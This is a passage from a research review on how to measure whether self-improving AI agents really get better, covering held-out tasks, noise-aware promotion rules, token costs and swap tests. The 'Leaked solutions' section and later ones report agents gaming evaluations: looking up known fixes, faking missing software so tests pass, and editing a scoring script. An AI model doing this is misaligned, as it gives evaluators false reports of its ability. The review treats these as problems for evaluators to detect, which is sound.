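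### Whether the gain carries over

Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The starting and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2% on those 34 tasks. With the evolved harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.2 points higher, GPT-5.4 scored the same and GPT-5.4 mini scored 1.4 points lower.

The edits help explain why. Evolution added some sensible general rules, such as producing a first version early and checking the requirements before finishing, but these solved few of the hard tasks. Many of the edits in harness scaling recorded the fix for a particular task. On a task to build the CompCert compiler, the agent had first installed the wrong version of Coq, a program it depends on. The task passed after the harness was revised to name the right version, allow more time, and list the installation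 commands in order. A capable agent could have discovered all of this during one attempt, and none of it helps with a different program.

This experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, since each of the 34 tasks is worth about three points in a single run. It also tested only one method of harness evolution, Agentic Harness Engineering, and left out the component that looks up harnesses other people have tuned for the benchmark. Harness changes found by other methods, such as ELITE, have carried over to new tasks.

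Partial transfer may be more typical. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 21 skills that had improved an agent's score on training tasks. Five kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. In one case, an edit changed the instruction "create a summary file when one is required" to a rule that always required the file. The training score rose by five points, and the score on new tasks fell by five.

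Despite this risk, some studies report final scores on the same tasks they used for the search. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) did so on Terminal-Bench 2 with *Meta-Harness*, a method that lets a coding agent read the code, scores and full logs of every earlier harness before it writes a new one. They argued that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams already tune their harnesses on it. They also checked the new harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the method reached 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built harness it started from. Given the held-out result above, this 1.7-point difference is weak evidence that the new harness is better in general.

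Their other experiments are more convincing. For text classification, they compared the search with asking for the same number of new harnesses independently. The best independent harness scored 44.2% on the search tasks, and the best from Meta-Harness scored 56.7%. The harness they selected also averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, against 70.2% for a leading hand-designed one. So the search found better harnesses than repeated guessing did, at least for text classification.

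### Long games

Wang and colleagues found a clear benefit from changing the harness in ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules, the controls and even the goal. The score for each level is

(human actions / agent actions)²

up to a maximum of 1.15, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person earns 0.25 for that level. Later levels count for more.

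They started from a strong existing harness called VISTA, with its memory switched off, and compared three arrangements on 25 games. Agents that could change their harness did so during the game:

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only its strategy | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory as well | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

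In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols that might be rotated or reflected. When it could change only its memory, it misread the symbols, tried combinations one by one, and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that compared the pixels of two symbols under every rotation and reflection, and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

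Reuse within the game explains much of the efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times. The agent writes a tool once and can benefit from it on every later move. A terminal task often ends before a new tool can save as much work as it took to write.

Wang and colleagues suggest several other reasons why games and terminal tasks differ. The models already solved most of Terminal-Bench, and many of their remaining failures may reflect limits in their reasoning, which editing the harness can't remove. A command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the solvable tasks. The models may also have trained on similar tasks. The games left more room for improvement, required the agent to adapt to unfamiliar rules, and gave feedback throughout.

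The ARC-AGI-3 comparison gave both methods the same limit of 2,000 game actions but did not match the number of tokens they used. Running a tool or thinking for longer did not count toward the limit or the score. A second experiment, on five games and simulators from the EdgeBench benchmark, gave both methods 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness. The average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These gains are much smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3, but the comparison is stricter.

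In both experiments the agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience helps with new games. Agents played chess, Go and Hex, revised their notes and tools after each batch of games, then played separate games that they could not learn from. In the harder chess setting, Claude Fable 5's score in those separate games rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, the average of the last five checkpoints.

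In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 of learning cost over the three games, Claude Fable 5 gained 57, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 14. Fable reached the highest scores, but its learning was fairly expensive. The ranking also depended on the game, since Sol got worse at the dungeon game NetHack. Singh and colleagues did not test how well an unchanged agent could have done by spending the same money on thinking longer about each move.

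### Notes compared with extra steps

An agent that stores notes uses tokens to write them, and the notes then lengthen its input at every step of a task that uses them. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compared three such systems, including ReasoningBank, with a plain agent that kept nothing between tasks, all working on website tasks. The agents with memory or skills could take up to 10 steps per task, while the plain agent could take up to 15.

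With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent completed 44.8% of tasks and used an average of 74,000 tokens per task. The best of the other systems completed 41.0% and used 107,000. The plain agent also had the highest average success rate with both other models tested, although with GPT-5.4-mini it used slightly more tokens than two of the three other systems.

The budgets were only roughly equal. An agent decides when to stop, so its token use can't be known in advance, and Hajimiri and colleagues used the step limit as an approximate control. The plain agent also received web pages with duplicate text removed. This mainly saved tokens, and with Gemini 3 Flash the 15-step agent beat the other systems even without it. Most of these tasks were largely unrelated, and memory could be more useful to an agent that works on the same program every day.

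### The price of checking every change

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how many tokens self-improvement uses while an agent works through a series of tasks. This "tax" covers making and checking updates, including updates the agent never adopts. The paper used two series, one with 105 repository tasks (15 in each of seven projects) and one with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent was scored on its first attempt at each task and could learn from the result only afterwards.

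The study compared an unchanged agent with five ways of learning. ReasoningBank stores lessons, EvoSkill searches for better sets of skills, and Meta-Harness and RRSI search for better harnesses. The fifth and simplest method keeps one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from recent failures and rewrites the note. This method doesn't test the new note or compare it with alternatives.

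The table gives each method's accuracy and total tokens, in millions, with the models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna:

| Method | DeepSeek, repositories | Luna, repositories | DeepSeek, terminal | Luna, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 43.8%, 488 | 38.1%, 180 | 69.7%, 186 | 66.3%, 79 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.0%, 521 | 37.1%, 191 | 69.7%, 199 | 67.4%, 85 |
| Meta-Harness | 45.7%, 977 | 40.0%, 496 | 77.5%, 763 | 65.2%, 318 |
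| EvoSkill | 41.0%, 1,167 | 40.0%, 612 | 71.9%, 899 | 68.5%, 359 |
| RRSI | 44.8%, 1,093 | 39.0%, 574 | 74.2%, 606 | 61.8%, 454 |
| Short note | 48.6%, 493 | 41.0%, 157 | 78.7%, 215 | 68.5%, 87 |

The note matched or beat the accuracy of the three search methods in every setting, while using 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. Its lead in accuracy was often tiny. For example, it solved 70 of the DeepSeek terminal tasks and Meta-Harness solved 69. Each method ran only once per setting, with the tasks in one order, so the large difference in token use is much better established than any difference in accuracy.

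Checking accounted for 74.8% of the improvement cost for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. To check a candidate, these methods run the agent again on completed tasks, and each run costs about as much as doing a task for a user. On the DeepSeek terminal tasks, EvoSkill spent 497 million tokens just retesting old sets of skills, compared with 182 million on the 89 tasks themselves. (ELITE avoids this expense by never attempting tasks during its search.)

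In one Meta-Harness update, the program spent about 604,000 tokens testing a candidate that could not replace the current harness. A candidate had to score strictly higher to replace it, and the current harness had already passed every checking task. Across the four learning methods other than the short note, between 23.7% and 63.6% of the improvement cost went to updates that no later task used.

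Some of this waste comes from how Zhang and colleagues adapted the methods. EvoSkill normally uses one fixed set of checking tasks, so it doesn't need to retest old skills as the set changes, and the original Meta-Harness doesn't require a strictly higher score. The methods were also designed to run once, before extended use, not after every four tasks.

The study did not include extra attempts by the unchanged agent. On the DeepSeek terminal tasks, Meta-Harness used enough additional tokens for about three more attempts at every task. The short note added only 3.6% to the token total on average, enough for an extra attempt at about one task in 28, so extra attempts using the same number of tokens could hardly have matched the note's gain of 4.7 points.

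### When an update pays for itself

Suppose an update costs C tokens and saves s tokens on each later task. After n tasks the net saving is ns − C, so the update pays for itself after

n = C/s tasks

If an agent uses 600,000 tokens to write and check a search tool that saves 20,000 tokens per task, it breaks even after 30 tasks. The token count has to include failed candidates. If the agent used 600,000 tokens on each of four tools to get one that worked, it would break even after 120 tasks.

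In one of the four settings, the repository tasks with GPT-6 Luna, the short note quickly saved more tokens than its updates used. The updates used 0.40 million tokens in total, and the agent used 23 million fewer tokens on the 105 tasks than the unchanged agent did. The saving was about 0.22 million tokens per task, so C/s is less than two tasks. Part of the saving could be chance, since there was only one run.

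In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model study an agent's past work and write skills to discourage waste, such as rereading the same code or rerunning tests when nothing had changed. For an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing the skills cost $37.59. The skills then saved about 14 cents per task on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 7 cents per task on 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. The total saving over the 300 tasks was about $35, slightly less than the skills cost to write. Spread over 3,000 tasks, the cost of writing them would add less than 2% to the cost of each task.

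Skills written by the researchers saved more, cutting this agent's cost by 42% on Verified and 33% on Pro. But the comparison leaves out the cost of writing those skills, and a person's time can easily cost more than $37.59.

Reusing an improver also lowers its cost per update. *Skill∞* (2026) improves the instructions that an agent follows when it optimizes skills. One round of improving these instructions costs as much as optimizing eleven skills, but spread over 83 skills, it adds less than 15% to the cost of optimizing each one.

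### What token counts leave out

Many useful updates never save any tokens. In the other three settings of the RSI Tax study, the short note made the agent use more tokens on its tasks, so s was negative and there was no break-even point. The note was worthwhile only if the additional solved tasks were worth the extra expense. If an update raises the chance of solving a task by Δp and a solved task is worth v, it pays off over n tasks when

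n(s + vΔp) > C

with everything measured in money. Suppose an update costs $40, makes each task 5 cents more expensive and solves two more tasks in every hundred. If a solved task is worth $10, the gain is 20 cents minus 5 cents per task, and the update pays for itself after 267 tasks.

On the DeepSeek terminal tasks, the agent with the short note solved eight more tasks than the unchanged agent and used 29 million more tokens, or 3.6 million per additional task. That is close to the 3.0 million tokens the unchanged agent used per solved task. Meta-Harness solved seven more tasks than the unchanged agent and used 577 million more tokens, or 82 million per additional task. Either could be worth the extra tokens if the bug is serious enough.

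Tokens also differ in price. About 98% of the tokens Meta-Harness and EvoSkill used for improvement were input, and providers usually charge less for input than for output, and less still for input the model has recently read. The difference in dollars could therefore be smaller than the difference in tokens. Learning after each task can also take longer, because the agent has to finish one task before it can use the lesson on the next, while an unchanged agent can work on a hundred tasks at once. Extra attempts can create work for people if someone has to read five patches and choose one.

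Whether a search is worthwhile can depend most on how many people will use the result. Meta-Harness spent 578 million tokens on improvement in the DeepSeek terminal run, which is a lot for 89 tasks. If a company used the resulting harness for a million tasks, the search would add only 578 tokens per task, while each task takes about two million. At that scale, even a small saving per task would justify a large search, provided the improvement holds up on the users' own tasks and with their model.

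## Telling a real improvement from a lucky score

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice usually gets two different scores. A loop that tries many changes and keeps the highest-scoring version will therefore seem to make progress even if none of the changes has any effect.

### A loop in which nothing improves

Suppose an agent proposes 99 useless changes to its harness, such as rewording a comment. The loop scores the original agent, then each changed version, and accepts a version whenever its score beats the highest so far.

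Once the loop has scored i agents, each is equally likely to hold the highest score, so the newest one sets a record with probability 1/i. Chen, Zhu and Zheng add up these probabilities to get the expected number of accepted changes:

1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The log of this run would show an agent that improved itself about four times, with a higher score each time.

The size of the false gain depends on the standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the agent's true success rate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard errors too high. For an agent that solves 60% of tasks and attempts 60 of them,

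standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60) ≈ 6.3 percentage points

so the apparent gain is 2.51 × 6.3, or about 16 points. A paper could report that its agent had improved from 60% to 76% when nothing that mattered had changed.

Sixty tasks is a realistic number, since Darwin and Huxley used 60 to guide their searches when Ren and colleagues compared them with ELITE. With all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the same useless loop would appear to gain only 5.5 points. Trying fewer changes helps less than using more tasks, since 25 useless changes tested on 60 tasks would still appear to gain about 12 points.

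### Why 16 points is an upper figure

The formula gives every task the same 60% chance of success, as if each test drew 60 new tasks. But real loops reuse one fixed set, in which the agent solves some tasks every time and others never. Those tasks add no random variation to the score. Suppose the agent always solves 24 of the 60, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 24 half the time. It still averages 60%, but the standard error falls to 4.1 points and the apparent gain to about 10.

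*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the model and harness together explained about 3%. Luck accounts for at most the other 65%, which also includes cases where a task suits one model better than another. If the same limit on luck's share applied to the 60-task example, the false gain would be at most 13 points. But these agents solved 84% to 98% of their tasks, so the share could be different for a weaker agent.

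The calculation also assumes that the errors in different scores are independent. But an edited agent shares most of its code with its parent and attempts the same tasks, so the errors in their scores tend to rise and fall together. In the extreme case, where every version gets the same results, a useless change never sets a record. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore treat the calculation as a reference point, not a limit on what real loops can do.

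A loop that edits the agent in response to failures on the scored tasks can also produce false gains by fitting the agent to those tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an experiment with RRSI, a method for searching over harnesses. The version without RRSI's safeguards against overfitting had the highest score on the tasks used in the search, 92.8, but on tasks of a different kind it averaged 40.3, within a point of the unedited harness.

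### Separate tasks for editing, choosing and reporting

The simplest remedy is to score the final agent on tasks that the loop never used. In the example with 99 useless changes, the expected gain on those tasks is zero.

Telling a real improvement from a lucky score takes three separate sets of tasks, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine: one for editing the agent, one for choosing between versions and one for the final score. A version chosen after 100 comparisons was probably lucky on the tasks used to choose it, so those tasks can't also provide the final score. A researcher who scores ten versions on the final set and publishes the best result has used that set for choosing too.

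How to divide the tasks depends on the claim. A random split puts Django tasks in every set, so a note about Django's validators can help in each set. This is fine if the agent will work only on Django, but someone claiming a general improvement should test it on other repositories. Ren and colleagues partly did so. Their 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks came from 11 repositories, while their 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks came from Django and Sphinx, a documentation tool. ELITE's gains on Verified therefore show improvement on new repositories, but only two were tested.

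The tasks an agent learns from should also be older than the tasks that test it. An agent that learns from a recent version of Django will see `\Z` in the username validators, which reveals the fix for the older bug. Ideally, the test tasks are also newer than the model's training data. Dan and colleagues mention two benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that keep collecting new bug reports for this reason.

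### A frozen twin and repeated loops

A score can change for reasons unrelated to the agent's updates, such as when someone repairs a faulty task or a package server goes down. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen one under the same conditions. Both should attempt the same held-out tasks at about the same time and with the same budget. If the claim is that learning beats extra attempts, the frozen agent's budget should also include whatever the updated agent used to learn.

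Comparing the updated agent with an identical one that didn't get the update is especially important when researchers choose tasks because the agent failed them. Suppose an agent solves each of 60 tasks half the time. It fails about 30 on its first run, and would solve about 15 of those on a second run even if nothing changed. If it updated its notes between the runs, the notes would seem to have fixed 15 tasks. MemDev-Bench avoided this mistake by running the agent again without memory. The agent solved about a third of the tasks it had mostly failed before.

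Researchers can also run the whole loop with shuffled feedback, or with changes that cannot help. This measures the false gain for a particular benchmark and search method without assuming that errors are independent.

Testing one evolved agent many times gives a good estimate of that agent's performance, but it doesn't show whether the loop would produce another agent as good. Checking that requires running the loop several times from the same starting point. If a loop produces no real improvement, its measured gain on held-out tasks will still be positive about half the time, so three positive runs in a row would happen by chance about one time in eight. The cost of repeated runs is often an obstacle, though methods such as ELITE are cheap enough to allow them.

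### Promotion rules that allow for noise

A loop can also require stronger evidence before it accepts a change, for example by comparing the old and new agents task by task. Suppose only one of the two agents solves each of 16 tasks, and the new agent solves 12 of them. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be a coin flip, and the new agent would have a 3.8% chance of solving at least 12. A loop that accepts a change when this chance is below 5% would accept this one.

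A 5% chance of accepting a useless change on each test is too high for a long loop. With 99 useless proposals, it would allow about five false acceptances, at least as many as accepting every change that sets a record score. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests solves this problem if the proposals don't depend on earlier results from the same tasks. In a self-improvement loop they do, because each acceptance gives some information about the scored tasks, and later changes build on the accepted ones.

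Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed a rule called REUSE for this situation. The part of the system that writes proposals can study separate development tasks as much as it likes. From the scored tasks it learns only which proposal, if any, the loop accepted. The scored tasks can therefore influence later proposals only through the history of these decisions, and REUSE divides the permitted chance of error among all the histories that could occur. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K proposals per round, each comparison may use

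δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

Here α is the permitted chance of any false acceptance in the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds ended with an acceptance. The K factors account for which proposal won each of those rounds (p factors) and for the choice in the current round (one factor). The other two terms keep the total of the allowances from exceeding α, however long the loop continues.

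Sun and colleagues tested this on a classification problem, predicting the type of forest cover at a location. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a machine learning program, for 200 rounds. They ran each method 30 times and counted a promotion as false if it did not improve accuracy on 50,000 other examples. The accuracy gains are in percentage points:

| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | False, all 30 runs | Gain with 2,000 scored examples | Gain with 10,000 |
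|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best proposal if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Search with a population of good versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Darwin's way of choosing parents | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 | 4.03 |
| 5% chance of error on each test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided evenly among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

The columns for accepted and false changes refer to the runs with 2,000 examples. The population search had the highest share of false promotions, at 20.7%, and REUSE had none.

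False promotions did little harm in this experiment, since keeping the best proposal led to the same final gain as REUSE. But REUSE lets a developer trust each accepted change. That matters more for coding agents, where useless rules can complicate a harness and later conflict with useful ones. With 10,000 examples, dividing the 5% evenly also avoided false promotions and gained nearly as much, so REUSE is most useful when the scored set is fairly small.

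Even so, a typical coding benchmark is much too small for it. With 60 tasks, eight proposals per round and α = 5%, a proposal in the first round would have to fix 11 tasks and break none. This assumes that half of each allowance goes to the task-by-task test and the other half to estimating the size of the gain. By the tenth round, after two accepted changes, a proposal would have to fix 30 tasks and break none. An agent that initially solved 60% of the tasks would have had only 24 failures to fix at the start, so it could never accept another change.

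*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes another approach, which uses new tasks for each decision and leaves a margin for differences between those tasks and real work. New tasks avoid the problem of reuse, but good coding tasks take a lot of work to make. For most loops, a modest acceptance rule followed by one large final test is probably more practical than a guarantee for every change.

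### What published studies test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers take these precautions. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 built and tested an improvement loop, and 90 of these described their own system as recursive self-improvement. They recorded 30 features of each study, including its claims, test tasks and the number of times the researchers ran the loop.

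| | All 90 studies | Human-coded sample (22 of the 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 45% |
| Tested the results of two or more runs of the loop | 22% | 14% |

The two columns differ partly because an AI assistant did the first round of coding and made many mistakes. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, one of which the audit later excluded, and a third reader settled the disagreements without knowing which codes came from whom. The AI and the person disagreed on 177 of 900 codes, and the third reader sided with the person on 174 of them, so the AI was wrong about one time in five. Chen, Zhu and Zheng clarified the rules and had the assistant recode the affected features, but nobody checked the individual codes for most of the other studies.

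These errors probably make research practice look better than it is. Studies outside the human-coded sample were coded as having independent test tasks noticeably more often. The 45% figure is therefore probably closer to the truth than the 60% figure, though with a sample of 22, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. The sample also supports the finding that repeated loops are rarer than independent test tasks.

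Of the 36 studies that did not clearly use independent test tasks, 14 also used their test tasks for selection, such as choosing which version to report. Five held out only part of the test, eight did not explain how they separated development and test tasks, and nine tested only on development tasks. To control for luck, only 19% of the 90 studies ran a loop with shuffled feedback or a similar control, and 19% used an acceptance rule that allowed for noise.

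The search missed papers that study similar systems under another name. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 20 well-known works on self-improvement, 18 of which their search had not found. Five of these tested repeated loops, a share similar to that in the main sample. The audit also covers only what papers report, so it can't count experiments that researchers ran but left out.

Two studies show why the final test matters. Athanor retested 23 of its best candidates, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. ECG-RSI, which trains a model to interpret heart recordings, reduced the model's error rate on the feedback tasks from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the gain was 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Judged on the feedback tasks alone, the later rounds would have looked much better.

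### Leaked solutions

Even a large, untouched test set is misleading if the agent can find the answers. Many coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects, so the fixes are on the internet and often in the models' training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that seemed almost impossible. One required a Django option named `edit_only`, which wasn't clear from the task description. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this option around version 4.1.

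Agents can also look up a fix while they work. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, which means the agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to represent. For example, a developer fixing a new bug could not copy a patch that has not been written yet.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written by Jain for the company behind Cursor, measured how often coding agents pass a benchmark by looking up the known fix. Jain had a second model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks, and it judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful ones. Opus usually found the fix on the web, and sometimes in the copy of the project's version history that came with the task. When Jain removed the later history and blocked most internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the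 score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus could evidently solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up, since its score fell by only 14 points.

Leaks can make one version of an agent look much better than another. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark covering several programming languages, Jain's results for two versions of Claude Opus were:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
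|---|---|---|---|
| With open access | 76.3% | 91.2% | 14.8 points |
| With restricted access | 76.1% | 82.0% | 6.0 points |

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that during reinforcement learning, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro suddenly jumped while its scores on other benchmarks did not. The model had learned to find reference solutions in the version history. Removing that history exposed further tricks, some of which no repair to the benchmark could prevent. A self-improving coding agent could also learn to search for existing fixes, and the loop would record only the higher score. Testing on several unrelated benchmarks is therefore a useful way to notice leaks that nobody thought to look for.

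An agent that has learned to find the answers in its environment can outscore a frozen copy of itself without getting better at coding. Both agents therefore need to be tested in an environment without the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one such setup, with no network access and no version history from after the bug report.

Dan and colleagues found that, with the network closed, some agents that could not download a piece of software built a fake version of it outside their patch. The fake let them pass the tests when the grader ran in the agent's own environment. Dan and colleagues now copy only the patch into a clean environment and test it there, which defeats this particular trick.

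### Tests that reject good work or accept bad work

A test is too strict if it checks details that the task never mentions. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. The Decoder describes a simpler case from SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

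Other tests are too weak. Dan and colleagues found a task that asked for a cache, which stores results for later use. The tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

Tests that require unstated details and tests that are too weak can both distort a measurement of self-improvement. If the improver can see the hidden tests, the agent may learn the unstated names and details they require, which will raise its score without improving its code. A weak test gives an unfinished patch the same reward as a complete one, so an update that makes the agent more thorough may not change its score.

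### Where SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro stand

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of the benchmark's flawed tests and leaked answers. Researchers still use it to compare two versions of an agent. This is more defensible if both versions use the same model and neither can look up the fixes.

*SWE-Bench Pro* originally described its tasks as resistant to contamination. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026 after judging about 30% of the tasks broken. OpenAI's automated review, supervised by researchers, found 200 broken tasks among the 731, and its human reviewers found 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that covered too little of the requested work. The human reviewers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the automated review for 4.1%.

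Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, released a second version in October. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. When instructions were disputed, one engineer corrected them, and another, who had not seen the original task or its solution, wrote a program from the corrected version. The team kept each correction only if that program passed the hidden tests.

On the repaired tasks, the leading models have almost no room to improve. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, failing only four tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. The weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Scores on a separate set of 51 hard tasks vary more, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the set is small. The researchers also chose those tasks partly because models had failed them, so even an unchanged agent might do better on a second attempt.

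The new version is still useful for testing weaker agents and for checking whether an update has broken something. If an agent fails a task that nearly every recent system solves, its developers should find out why. An update can also change how many tokens an agent uses, even if its score stays about the same. The model Kimi K3 solved about the same share of tasks in two harnesses but used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in the other. However, the repairs can't remove the public fixes from a model's training data, so these scores may still reflect some memorization.

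### Matching claims to evidence

Researchers make different claims about self-improvement, and each needs its own test. A loop can reliably produce a better agent even if most of the gain comes in the first round, and a single run can improve steadily without showing that another run would do the same. In every case, the grader must not share the errors of the judge that guided the loop. (A claim that the improver itself has become better needs a swap test.) The last column gives the share of the audited studies that reported the main test for each claim:

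| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short | Studies reporting the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is better | The final agent beats the original on tasks unused for any editing or selection, with the same budget per task | A higher score on the tasks that guided the loop, or a count of accepted changes | 60% of all 90 |
| The gains accumulate | Scores after successive rounds, or at checkpoints chosen in advance, on one fixed set of held-out tasks | Rising scores on the selection tasks, or a single held-out test at the end | 60% of the 45 that made this claim |
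| The gains repeat | Held-out results from at least two independent runs of the whole loop, with the variation between them | Repeated tests of one evolved agent | 22% of all 90 |

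## Whether the improver itself gets better

Suppose an agent has edited itself for ten rounds, and the tenth version solves far more tasks than the first. The tenth version may also be better at editing agents. If so, the next ten rounds should achieve more than they would have with the first version as the editor. The tenth version's score can't show whether its editing has improved, because the improver changed along with the agent it was working on.

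### Why a rising score is not enough

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate the problem with two agents, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by an average of 0.1 and B's by 0.8. Agent A might have dozens of separate faults, while B has a good harness with one misspelled command that ruins every patch, which almost any improver would find.

If a loop's early improver works on A and its later improver works on B, the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The later improver looks eight times as good, but the two are equally good. There are four possible pairings, and the loop reveals only two of them:

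| | Early improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.1 | not tried |
| Agent B | not tried | 0.8 |

If the later improver would have gained 0.1 starting from A, and the early improver 0.8 starting from B, the change of improver made no difference. If those gains would have been 0.6 and 0.2, the later improver is much better. The loop's record is the same in both cases. Repeating the loop doesn't help when the improver is part of the agent, because every run that reaches B then uses the improver B contains.

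Conversely, an improver that is getting better may appear to be getting worse, because an agent that already solves 95% of its tasks can gain at most five percentage points.

### The swap test

Filling in the table requires pairing improvers with agents they did not edit during the loop. In a swap test, an experimenter gives an early and a later improver copies of the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares the agents they produce on held-out tasks. If the agent edits itself, the experimenter has to separate its role as editor from its role as the agent being edited. For example, version 1 and version 10 could each edit a copy of version 5.

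Everything except the improver has to match, and A and B show that equal scores aren't enough. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count one system, SwarmRSI, as having passed through a swap test because the research records it carried over to new tasks included parts of solutions. The result also applies only to the starting agent used. A later improver might be better at untangling A and no better at correcting B's misspelling, so it is safer to average over several starting agents. (Huxley's lineage estimate also judges an agent by its descendants, but each lineage starts from a different agent.)

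A more common experiment compares two runs that start from the same agent. In one the improver can change, and in the other the original improver makes every edit. This tests whether letting the improver change helps in practice. But after the first round the two runs are working on different agents, so the run with the changing improver could score higher because an early edit led to an agent like B, even if its last improver is no better than its first. Darwin's 11-point advantage over the version with a fixed improver came from an experiment of this kind.

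### An agent that rewrites a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that includes both an improvement loop and a swap test. An outer agent rewrites the harness of a research agent, which tries to improve code for a measurable goal. The research agent's tasks are training machine learning models, finding good heuristics for hard optimization problems, and improving other agents' harnesses.

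The research agent starts with working code and repeatedly proposes changes until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. It sees a public score for each attempt and chooses one solution to submit. Each submission also gets a hidden score on separate data, and the agent's grade is the average of these hidden scores over all the tasks. The outer agent can read the code and grades of earlier research agents. It edits the best one so far, and the edited version replaces that one if it gets a higher grade.

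Hiding the deciding scores affected which rewrites the system kept. About a quarter of the working rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores.

The main run tried 99 rewrites over eight days. It accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

That human-built agent was also the outer agent throughout the run, so the improver never changed. The run therefore isn't recursive in the sense used here, which requires the updated agent to carry out the next round, and its rising grade isn't evidence that the improver got better.

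### How much of the gain is real

Srikanth and colleagues ran AIDE² three times, and the runs accepted seven, two and four changes, an average of 4.3. Under the simple assumptions of the earlier calculation, a loop with 99 useless proposals would accept 4.2 on average, and seven or more about one time in nine. The number of accepted changes is therefore not evidence of improvement.

The timing of the acceptances is slightly more informative. Chance acceptances come mostly early, because the highest score so far gets harder to beat. After the 25th proposal, chance alone would add about 1.3 acceptances, while the main run added five. But this was the most successful of the three runs, and scores in a real loop don't exactly follow the assumptions behind the chance estimate.

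Part of the higher grade may also have come from a repair to the scoring rather than from better research. One task's hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair was reasonable, but it shows that the agent's code could affect how its work was scored.

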